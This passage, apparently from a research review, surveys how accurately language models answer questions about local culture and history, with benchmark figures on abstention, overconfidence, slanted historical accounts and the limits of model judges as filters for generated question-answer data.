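Models are ranked by F score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. For Claude Opus 4.7 these are 39.5% and 64.5%, which gives an F score of 49.0. The score equals correct answers divided by the sum of correct answers, wrong answers and half the abstentions. Because an abstention counts half as much as an error, a guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F, or about 25% for Claude Opus 4.7.

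Deducting a full point for each error, as in the last column, would move Claude Opus 4.7 from seventh place among the 21 models to second. Deducting three points would put every model below zero, though the models were not told of any penalty. Wrong answers matter most to someone building a dataset, because they may enter the collection unnoticed, while an abstention leaves a visible gap. Despite its abstentions, Claude was no more reliable on the questions it did answer than Gemini, which was right in 69.6% of its attempts.

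**Differences between languages.** Gemini's scores ranged from 52.8 in Japanese to 79.7 in French, and GPT-5.5's from 44.5 in Chinese to 66.5 in French. Neither model did best in English. The gaps are partly due to the questions, because the Japanese set contains more deep history and the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier.

Comparing models within one language is safer. In Chinese, the higher setting of Doubao 2.0 Pro, made by ByteDance, the company behind the test, came within about a point of Gemini, but in Japanese it was 25 points behind. This fits the paper's view that a model's local knowledge depends on the text it was trained on. Two small models provide much weaker evidence for the same view. Of 84 French questions, a French-oriented model answered 11 correctly (13%) and a general model of the same size answered 3 (4%).

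Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, while its predecessor scored 43.9 and 51.0. It seems unlikely that the newer model lost so much knowledge, and more frequent abstention may explain a good part of the drop, but the paper gives no abstention figures by language. It also leaves out Hindi, Arabic, Swahili and all small languages, such as Icelandic.

**Overconfidence.** In a separate experiment, models gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. When they claimed over 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. The researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 34 points for GPT-5.2, which they call reasonable, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68 for Qwen3-Next. Gemini's gap is hard to reconcile with its 68% accuracy in the main results, since claiming complete certainty every time would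 have produced a gap of 32 points at that accuracy. Its accuracy was probably lower in this experiment, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as absolute values.

Asking a model the same question up to 32 times often produced a correct answer among the wrong ones. This helps only if someone can identify the correct answer. A generator could discard answers that vary between samples, roughly as the *Nature* experiment did, but this would miss errors that recur. Huang and colleagues found that 68% of the confident errors in their finished models recurred under repeated sampling.

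Web search results raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek had answered 39% correctly in the main test, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. In a related test, scores rose from 21.1 to 25.9 with search, and to 25.5 when the researchers instead translated the questions into English. But they found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. As with Irion County, a model may retrieve what it has learned more easily in one language than in another.

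Wrong customs, beliefs and symbols made up 47% of the errors, confused historical events or dates made up 21%, and wrong local terms or idioms made up 19%. One Russian question is about the first congress of doctors from Tver's *zemstvo*, a provincial council, which opened in Tver on June 7, 1871. A wrong answer describing another congress would read just as smoothly.

Flaws in the test cause some of the failures. One question asks when Brazil became a kingdom and gives 1916 as the reference answer instead of 1815. Another asks for "the" Brazilian idiom that expresses anger, though there is more than one. Reviewers could also replace questions that three trial models usually answered correctly, which lowers the scores. The results therefore reflect how well models know obscure local facts more than how well they answer everyday questions.

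### Questions about people

Questions about people were the hardest when Arnardóttir and colleagues tested earlier models on their Icelandic dataset. Those models are now outdated, but the difficulty has a plausible explanation. A model may be able to infer the region or language from a place name, but it can't infer a philosopher's birthday or the title of her thesis from her name.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different answers, all wrong. ChatGPT correctly named Carnegie Mellon University but gave the year as 2002 instead of 2001. The others gave Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. Each answer is believable for an American computer scientist,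 so a reviewer could not reject it as implausible.

People can settle such cases from memory when the facts concern their own lives, but most historical figures are no longer alive to check the entries about them. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could recognize every invented claim. Leading models could also identify known false statements about him, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1.

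### With and without the passage

Naik and colleagues used their dataset of Indian temples to compare closed-book answering directly with reading. They gave five models 616 questions of each of three types, first without the source passage and then with it. All three measures have a maximum of 1.

| Question type | Passage | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GLM-5.3 | Muse Glimmer 30B |
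|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Without | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Yes-or-no questions | With | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Short facts | Without | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Short facts | With | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Explanations | Without | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Explanations | With | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

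Having the passage affected the results far more than the choice of model did. Muse Glimmer was the weakest model in every category without the passage and the best at explanations with it. GPT-6 Luna did no better from memory than the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

The passages all came from English Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, so the models may well have been trained on the relevant articles. These scores seem to reflect the models' poor retention of facts that appear in only a few places. A lack of material in the right language cannot explain them.

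The scores for short facts measure the words a reply shares with the reference answer, not the percentage of correct answers. The median reference answer is eight tokens long. If two of those tokens contain the fact, a reply with just those two would score only 0.4. Scores with the passage are also inflated, because the passage gives the model the wording that the generator used to write the reference answer. The yes-or-no results are easier to interpret. Guessing would score about 0.5 on those questions, and the models scored 0.62 to 0.81 from memory and 0.93 to 0.98 with the passage.

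A generator that writes question-answer pairs from memory is answering closed-book. If GPT-5.5 had to supply reference answers this way to questions like those in MSQA, more than two in five would be wrong. A generator that chooses its own questions will probably do better, because it can stick to subjects that are common in its training text. But it will then cover fewer subjects, and a prompt that pushes it toward obscure ones is likely to bring the errors back. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on a similar trade-off, which found that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

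Writing questions and answers from a passage avoids much of this problem, but the passage may itself be wrong, as in the small Wikipedias full of uncorrected machine translation. The generator may also add a detail from memory, such as Kelvara's town mill, or a name that isn't in the article, such as the invented Sigurjón Nordal.

Models also make mistakes about text in the prompt. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. The remaining 2% to 7% of errors on yes-or-no questions about temples may come partly from similar mistakes and from faulty reference answers.

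A system that has to find its own passages can also retrieve a text about the wrong festival or town and copy from it faithfully. Even with the right passage, the generator still has to make some judgments. An accurate article about Lamp Night would supply the date and the story of the flood, but a generator could still add the comparison with Halloween, because nothing in the article rules it out.

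## How accounts of the past become slanted

There may be several right answers to why Kelvara expelled its ferrymen, but only one to when the town flooded. Even an accurate answer about the expulsion can mislead through what it leaves out or the names it uses. The table gives an example of each of four faults in historical answers.

| Fault | Question | Stored answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
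| Wrong fact | Which dynasty ruled China in 1600? | The Qing. | The Ming ruled until 1644. |
| Disputed view stated as settled | Who invented the radio? | Guglielmo Marconi. | Russians credit Alexander Popov, and the dispute is a real one. |
| True but one-sided selection | What happened at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union in 1957? | A waste tank exploded at an industrial site. | The explosion spread radiation across the Urals, and officials hid it. |
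| Modern category imposed on the past | Which country does the legacy of Goguryeo belong to? | South Korea. | Goguryeo was an ancient kingdom on land now in China and Korea, long before either modern state existed. |

An answer can have more than one of these faults. The answer about Goguryeo also takes a side in a dispute between South Korea and China. Changing it to "both countries claim it" would fix that, but the question would still assume that an ancient kingdom must belong to a present-day country.

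### Wrong facts

The broadest test of historical facts draws on Seshat, a databank in which researchers have recorded information about past societies since 2011. *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), turns about 36,000 Seshat entries, covering some 600 societies, into multiple-choice questions. Each question asks whether a society had some feature, such as writing, in a given period. The options are "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred options are for cases where scholars had little direct evidence and reasoned from indirect signs.

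"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions. The team therefore averaged each model's success rate across the four answers, so that always choosing "present" would score 25%, the same as random guessing. The seven models scored from 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on a test of high-school world history.

The models struggled with more than telling evidence from inference. When the only choices were "present" and "absent", GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether or not the models also had to separate evidence from inference, GPT-4o's score was about 26% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

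Short reference answers in question-answer data tend to drop the distinction between evidence and inference. "Yes, they had writing" could mean that archaeologists have found inscriptions or that they have only inferred that some existed. Short answers can also hide disagreement about numbers. Hauser and colleagues note that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million, so a reference answer with a single figure presents one side of a scholarly disagreement as fact.

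GPT-4 Turbo did best on Latin America (49.2%) and worst on Oceania (38.0%) and sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%). Europe came sixth of the eight regions, at 44.4%, so the results don't show a simple preference for Western history. Scores were higher for the distant past, at 55.3% for 8000 to 6000 BCE (with a wide margin of error) compared with 38.7% for 1500 to 2000 CE. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the complexity of later periods makes them harder for models. Early societies are probably also easier to guess about, for example that a Stone Age village had no law courts.

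The databank relies mostly on English-language scholarship. Experts had reviewed only 14,000 of its entries, though the team expects further review to change fewer than 5% of them.

This test lacks scores for later models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* results page lists only the original seven. The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where several of the researchers work, has said it looks forward to testing newer models such as OpenAI's o3. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey from June 2026, reports that nobody has systematically tested dedicated reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on historical tasks.

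*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tests later models on research-level history tasks based on the Chinese imperial examinations. On its stricter score, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B barely approached 30, and most models stayed below 15. Models trained on large amounts of Chinese text consistently scored higher than Llama-4-Scout and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on open-ended history tasks from Poland's school-leaving exam, cites earlier work in which models did worse on material from outside the English-speaking world, including French material. Given GPT-4 Turbo's high score on high-school history, a recent model will probably get the textbook version of a well-known event right, but it may be much less dependable on specialist questions.

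### Disputed views stated as settled

Recent models usually acknowledge a dispute if they have room to. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. Of the 75,896 responses, collected in twelve languages, 4.6% named one claimant and ignored the rest, 34.9% put one claimant first but mentioned a rival or the dispute, and 60.5% presented the matter as open.

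That 4.6% probably understates the risk for question-answer data. Many of the prompts named two rivals ("Who invented X, A or B?"), which signaled a dispute to the model. The responses also averaged roughly 700 tokens, and longer ones named more claimants. By contrast, the median short answer in the temple dataset by Naik and colleagues is eight tokens long. A model that has to answer "Who invented the radio?" in eight tokens will almost certainly give one name.

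A model may name different people in different languages. Popov appeared in 85% of the Russian answers about radio but in about half of those in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared 19 percentage points more often in Chinese answers, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared 15 points more often in Portuguese ones. Marconi, Bell, Newton and the Wright brothers appeared in 98% to 100% of answers whatever the language. Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the others, so extra length does not explain the pattern.

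*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found a similar split. Answers in different languages agreed almost perfectly on Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania, where historians largely agree, but diverged on subjects tied to national narratives. The Hungarian answers departed from the consensus on the population history of Transylvania, a region that Hungary once ruled. A team that generates pairs in one language could therefore unintentionally collect a single national version, and a team that merges pairs from several languages could end up with contradictory reference answers.

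### True statements that leave out the worst

Omission is harder to spot, because every sentence in the answer may be true. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) looked for both omission and outright distortion. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, and more than half of the events took place between 1945 and 1990. They chose the events themselves, aiming for a range of regions and of event types, such as wars, genocides, colonial rule and propaganda.

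For each event, the researchers wrote a factual version based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist version that some government or movement has promoted. In the factual version of the Kyshtym disaster, radiation contaminated villages, and the authorities evacuated them but kept the accident secret. In the revisionist version, it was a small industrial accident, and reports of radiation were rumors or foreign lies.

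A model then wrote eleven neutral prompts about each event, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. A second set of prompts pushed for the revisionist version, for example by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations". Three model judges decided by majority whether each response was closer to the factual version. The table shows the percentage of responses that failed.

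| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts asking for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

With neutral prompts, only 0.8% to 4.2% of the models' failures were answers that endorsed the revisionist version outright. Far more often, the answer softened the event or gave both versions equal weight. For GPT-4.1-mini, softening and omission accounted for 54.5% of the failures. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a state-caused famine "agricultural difficulties".

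The failure rates measure more than slant. One model, asked for a museum label about a Soviet industrial accident in 1957, described a dam breach that never happened, and the scoring has no separate category for such hallucinations. Lack of knowledge may also explain much of the difference between the failure rates for Guinea (38%) and Germany (11%). The researchers suggest that a shortage of English-language documentation plays a part. One prompt type also asks for a paragraph on each side of a debate, and a response that does this without saying which side is right can fail for false balance.

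No professional historians took part, and most of the sources were in English or came from Western scholarship. Seven countries supply 84% of the events, with 100 from China and only two each from the United States and the United Kingdom. A model could therefore score well on this test while giving a sanitized account of British colonial rule.

The judges also differed in strictness, with one failing 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral responses and another failing 28%. People checked only 30 responses, and the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86% of the time. All five models are small or medium-sized and now old, so the ranking of formats may be more useful than the exact rates. Social posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches failed most often, while fact checks, textbook chapters and structured records failed least often. Even a short structured record has fields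 for casualties and sources, which may make it harder to leave out the victims. Designers of reference answers could require similar details for violent events.

Even when the goal is accurate pairs, a generator that has to follow a slanted source passage is in a similar position to one prompted for revisionism, though Ortu and colleagues did not test this. Wikipedia passages can be slanted even when they cite their sources properly. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada. In this 1330 battle, Wallachia, a principality in what is now Romania, fought Hungary.

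A model classified each citation by the national account it supported, and its labels largely agreed with those of two human annotators. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian account of a heroic defense and 2% supported the Hungarian account of a treacherous trap. In the Hungarian article, 23% supported the Romanian account and 25% the Hungarian. In the English article, 32% supported the Romanian account and none supported the Hungarian. Only two of the sources appeared in more than one edition. A question-answer pair generated from the Romanian article could be faithful to its passage and still present only one side.

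### Modern categories and a comparison of American and Chinese models

Questions about the past often contain a modern category. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked models about four East Asian disputes and included a multiple-choice question about Goguryeo. The Korean model consistently favored Korea's position, even when the prompt was in another language. Open questions more often produced neutral or noncommittal answers, which the study counted as invalid. For a dataset maker, some of those answers might be better than any of the multiple-choice options.

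*Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models* (Celli and Samal, 2025) compares American and Chinese models using a prompt that also applies later concepts to earlier periods. The study asked six models to act as historians and fill in a table about Iran, the United States, China, Russia and France at 50-year intervals from 1600 to 2000. For each date, the models had to give the state's name and codes for its population, territory, social structure and source of elite power. The scale for social structure runs from "egalitarian/democratic" to "totalitarian", a twentieth-century term, and the prompt asks about the United States from 1600, before the country existed. The models could leave a value blank but almost never did.

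Celli and Samal hypothesized that tables from models developed in the same culture would correlate much more closely than tables from different cultures. For social structure and population, they could not reject the null hypothesis that origin made no significant difference. They report support for their hypothesis on elite power and territory, and only for the largest models. On elite power, correlations between models from the same country ranged from 0.46 to 0.82, while those for the three cross-country pairs were 0.19, 0.34 and 0.54. The Chinese models tended to attribute power to force, and the American ones to wealth and the management of opinion. The two groups differed most about France.

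This is weak evidence of a national slant, for several reasons:

- The largest "American" model, Perplexity's R1 1776, is a modified version of DeepSeek R1, which is Chinese and was the model it was compared with.
- The codes for elite power are labels rather than amounts. Force is 0.1, opinion management 0.2 and wealth 0.3, so a model that answers "force" once and "wealth" once averages out at opinion management, which it never mentioned.
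- Each model filled in the table only once, and a second run might have differed.
- The territory result may be plain error. DeepSeek's figures had a correlation of only 0.40 with the real ones, while those of Qwen2, another Chinese model, reached 0.90.

The study also counted 29 cases in which a model put a state in the wrong period, such as placing the Qing dynasty in 1600 or extending Safavid Iran to 2000. Chinese models made 24 of these errors, but 21 of those came from Yi-1.5, a fairly small model, and DeepSeek made none. The count therefore reflects Yi-1.5's weakness more than a Chinese view of history.

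### Following an official account

If a generator's default answers depend on the language, the source and perhaps the developer, a project needs a rule for disputed events. CuCu, the Korean system that turns a national curriculum into question-answer pairs, uses the curriculum as its rule. Yoo and colleagues decline to judge unresolved controversies because that would add their own subjective judgments. For territorial names, they follow South Korea's foreign ministry. Answers must use "Dokdo" for the islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims as Takeshima, and must include "East Sea" whenever they mention the Sea of Japan.

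This rule is useful because anyone can easily check whether an answer follows the ministry's usage, whereas a reviewer can't determine who owns the islets. The check found some Japanese-language answers that used only "Takeshima" or "Sea of Japan", and some answers in other languages that left out details of events such as the March First Movement, a major uprising against Japanese colonial rule. Declaring a standpoint also lets users decide whether the dataset suits them, which they can't do if nobody has noticed the slant.

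The objection is that the dataset passes on an official version of history. One of its questions requires the model to explain why Dokdo belongs to South Korea, which leaves out the possibility that the claim is disputed. A Japanese dataset built by the same method could include a question about why Dokdo belongs to Japan, and reviewers in each country could approve their own dataset. Yoo and colleagues had people rate a sample of question-answer pairs for "cultural appropriateness", and the averages ranged from 8.7 to 9.7 out of 10. But the criteria include adherence to the ministry's position, so a high score partly measures agreement with the government.

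Official accounts can also introduce the omissions that HistoricalMisinfo tests for. One entry concerns Japanese school textbooks that played down wartime atrocities. If Kelvara's curriculum said that the ferrymen "moved away" in 1793, a system like CuCu could repeat the phrase, and a reviewer who checked it against the curriculum would pass it. Yoo and colleagues urge anyone adapting the method to examine the curriculum first.

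CuCu's standpoint is also less visible than it could be. The paper states this standpoint, but the prompt used to generate the answers includes an instruction to reflect the curriculum without mentioning the curriculum. A model trained on the question-answer pairs therefore learns the standpoint without learning whose it is.

### Attributing each view to those who hold it

The alternative is to say who believes what. Creanga and colleagues tried this with the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. They extracted conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles. One article might call the raid a victory and the other a failed assassination. A model then summarized the claims under four different prompts, and a separate model scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

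| Instruction to the model | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| State what each source says and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model often chose one side's version. The last prompt's perfect score is less impressive because that prompt asks the model to attribute claims without endorsing any, which is how the researchers define neutrality. The test also covers only one event. Still, all three more specific instructions did far better than the plain one, and they are easy to add to a generation prompt.

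Attribution takes more words than a short reference answer allows, and it can cover only the views in the sources, so unpublished accounts will still be missing. It can also make a falsehood look respectable, as an answer would if it presented Holocaust denial and the historical record as two competing views. Creanga and colleagues point out that reporting a disagreement over facts, such as the number of casualties, does not make every claim equally valid. Someone who knows the evidence still has to decide which disputes are genuine.

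For territorial disputes, a small change of wording would combine many strengths of both approaches. CuCu's question could become "Why does South Korea regard Dokdo as its territory?", and the answer could begin "The South Korean government holds that" and mention Japan's claim. A reviewer could still check the answer against the ministry's published position, and the answer would be accurate whichever country has the better case.

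## How automatic filters and model judges let errors through

Only a reader who knows a dispute can check whether an answer takes one side of it, and few teams can afford to hire such a reader for 100,000 pairs. Most large projects therefore use software to choose which pairs to keep. Some have the generator rate its confidence in each pair. Others give a model judge the pair and its source passage or, if there is no passage, prompt the judge to rely on its training. The table shows what each filter could catch in the pairs about Lamp Night in Kelvara.

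| Fault | Generator's confidence score | Judge with the passage | Judge without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date differs from the one in the passage | Only if the generator was unsure | Probably | Only if the judge knows the date |
| The generator added the town mill from memory | Only if the generator was unsure | Probably | Unlikely |
| The passage itself has the wrong date | No | No | Only if the judge knows the date |
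| The answer compares the festival to Halloween | No | Perhaps, as an unsupported claim | Perhaps |
| The answer calls the rite "quaint" | No | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| No pair mentions who the ferrymen were | No | No | No |

### The generator's own confidence

Naik and colleagues had Llama 4 Scout write 131,494 question-answer pairs about Indian temples and attach a confidence score to each. Very few pairs scored below 0.99 out of 1. Explanatory questions had the largest share of lower scores, at about 4%. But when three people each rated the same 200 pairs, they judged the answer fully correct in only 61.3% of ratings, partly correct in 22.8% and incorrect in 15.8%. A filter based on the confidence scores would have kept nearly every pair, including most of the incorrect ones.

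Other small models behave in the same way. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100. When a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher confidence score 47% of the time, whereas random scores would give 50%. About 68% of the model's factual answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80.

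*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. But *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which the link between confidence and accuracy depended strongly on how researchers asked for the confidence rating.

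An experiment in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests why the scores are so uninformative. The researchers took questions that a small Qwen model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer before asking how confident it was. Confidence fell by a similar amount for every replacement they tried, including the correct answer. They conclude that the score mostly reflects which answer the model has committed to, and hardly at all whether that answer is right.

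Models also rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers both as the model's earlier reply and as part of the user's message. When asked for a percentage, the models were on average 18 points more confident in answers presented as their own. When they had to choose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points.

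This suggests an easy improvement: showing the generator its pair as if a user had written it. In the experiment, this brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. But a filter works only if good and bad pairs get different scores, and lowering every score by 18 points would leave their order unchanged.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the probabilities a model assigns to its words separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than its stated confidence does. But any measure of the generator's uncertainty will miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

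### A judge that reads the passage

A separate judge model that is given the passage only has to detect when the question-answer pair disagrees with it, which requires no knowledge of Indian temples. Naik and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash, from a different developer than their generator, to score each pair from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including clarity, correctness and faithfulness to the passage. They kept only the pairs that scored 5 for correctness, which left 98,677 pairs, or 75.0%.

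The 200 pairs that people rated came from the collection before this filtering, so the two results give a minimum for what slipped through. Out of every 100 pairs, the judge kept 75. If the sample represents the whole collection, about 61.3 of the 100 deserve the top mark. Even if the judge kept all of those, the other 13.7 pairs it kept must fall short:

(75.0 − 61.3) ÷ 75.0 = 18.3%

In the finished dataset, that is about 18,000 pairs. The true number is higher if the judge also rejected some good pairs, because each of them would leave room for another flawed one. Several caveats apply:

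- Falling short of the top mark includes being partly correct. The judge rejected 25% of the pairs and only 15.8% of ratings were "incorrect", so it could in principle have removed every incorrect pair.
- The 61.3% is a share of ratings, not of pairs. Strictly, the result means that a rater picked at random would withhold the top mark from at least 18% of the kept pairs. The paper does not report how often the three raters agreed, and a majority of them may have approved more than 61% of the pairs.
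- A sample of 200 pairs is small. Sampling error alone could put the minimum anywhere from about 9% to 27%.
- Explanatory questions made up 11.5% of the sample but about 17% of the full collection. The judge kept only 51.3% of these, compared with about 80% of the shorter types. Repeating the calculation by type raises the minimum to about 21%, though the sample had only 23 explanatory pairs.

Naik and colleagues also had little evidence for their choice of judge. They compared four candidates on 20 pairs and chose DeepSeek because it agreed with the human ratings 91% of the time at the lowest cost. But if two assessors agree on 91% of pairs, the shares they approve can differ by at most 9 percentage points, and here the difference was 13.7 points. Either the 20 pairs were unrepresentative, or the comparison was more lenient and counted "partly correct" as approval. Naik and colleagues recommend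 a human audit of the kept pairs and using several judges.

The filter also did not use most of the judge's scores, so an unclear question could stay in the dataset if its answer scored 5. Human raters did not mark the question as clear in about 10% of their ratings. The judge could not detect mistakes in the Wikipedia passage itself.

### How well judges check translations

Translation is a good test of this type of filter, because the original contains everything that the translation should. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, the team from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used leading models to translate English test questions into Indian languages. A judge compared each translation with the original, listed the errors and scored it out of 100. Translations that scored at least 98 passed. A model corrected the others, and the judge scored them again.

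The model judge passed 89.8% of the items at the first attempt and 48.5% of the corrected ones. By its ratings, the number of items with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170. Native speakers then reviewed a random 20% of the accepted items and judged 26.9% of that sample invalid. The most common remaining errors were English terms left untranslated or spelled out in the local script, mistranslations, and missing or repeated content.

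The paper's text describes this sample as 20% of all items that passed, but a diagram describes it as 20% of those that passed after correction. If the diagram is right, the error rate among items accepted on the first attempt could be lower.

Results varied greatly between languages. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali items valid, but only 49.2% of the Urdu items and 46.6% of the Tamil ones. The share of items they edited ranged from 35.2% in Odia to 82.0% in Punjabi. They edited 60.3% of the Nepali items even though nearly all were valid, so many edits must have improved wording that was already acceptable. A high edit rate therefore doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed. A project-wide average would also mislead a team that works only in Tamil.

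For the larger collection of training data, the same project used one model, Gemma 4 31B, to translate into twelve of the languages, judge the results and rewrite the poor ones. The team acknowledges that the model may favor its own work. To test the judge, the team planted errors in translations: changed names and numbers, missing information, reversed meanings and stray English. The judge was worst at detecting missing information and stray English. Native speakers also found both kinds of error in the test questions.

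An overall score can also hide a specific fault. The translator sometimes wrongly changed digits in formulas and web addresses. Removing one line from its prompt cut these errors from 1,012 to 607, but the average score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. A simple program that compares the digits in the original and the translation would be a better check for this fault than a judge's general impression.

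### A judge that relies on its own knowledge

Without a source passage, the judge must rely on what it learned in training, as the generator did. Suppose the generator writes that Kelvara flooded in 1738. A judge that learned the correct year, 1783, will reject the pair, and so will one that learned a different wrong year, such as 1745. The error gets through if the judge also learned 1738, or if it learned no date and rates the answer plausible. A second model is therefore less useful the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

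Models share mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

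Kim and colleagues then judged other models by treating one model's answers as correct. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, because the judge approved mistakes that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge rejected correct answers that differed from its own. A filter that works this way could harm a dataset about local culture by passing common misconceptions and discarding the correct but obscure facts that such a dataset most needs.

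Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of models choose the better of two replies and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. They estimated how many fully independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, and r was 0.206. That gives 10 ÷ 2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges.

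A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was far more accurate, with each model right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors were correlated (r = 0.56), so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same test, however, a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

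Switching to another kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the two made mostly the same errors. Using one to back up the other brought only small gains.

In small languages, a model judge may not be able to assess the writing, let alone the facts. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared scores from model judges with those from native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was moderate for grammar (0.46), weaker for coherence (0.33), and not statistically significant for whether the text was proper Bashkir (0.16). On this last criterion, the judges rated the output of an old GPT-2 model above that of a much larger Russian model, while the native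 speakers rated the larger model's output higher.

Many projects would miss such a problem because they don't look for it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed how researchers use model judges. Eight of the papers it covered reported no comparison of the judge with people or with known correct answers, and three of those eight involved text in low-resource languages.

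### The errors that people notice and judges miss

*JuICE* is the most direct test of whether judges notice cultural errors. Two of 44 native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked errors in each of its 1,050 responses about four countries. Native speakers then checked the marks, leaving 7,470 errors.

Thick errors, which involve connotation, fit or missing context, made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT found. Among the errors people found, the share ranged from 36% for Bangladeshi responses in Bengali to 70% for American responses. The Bengali share may be lower because frequent language mistakes distracted readers from subtler problems.

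The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. They scored each model by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's marks that matched a confirmed error) with recall (the share of confirmed errors it found). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.51, with a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 had higher precision than Gemini, at 0.55, but a recall of only 0.36.

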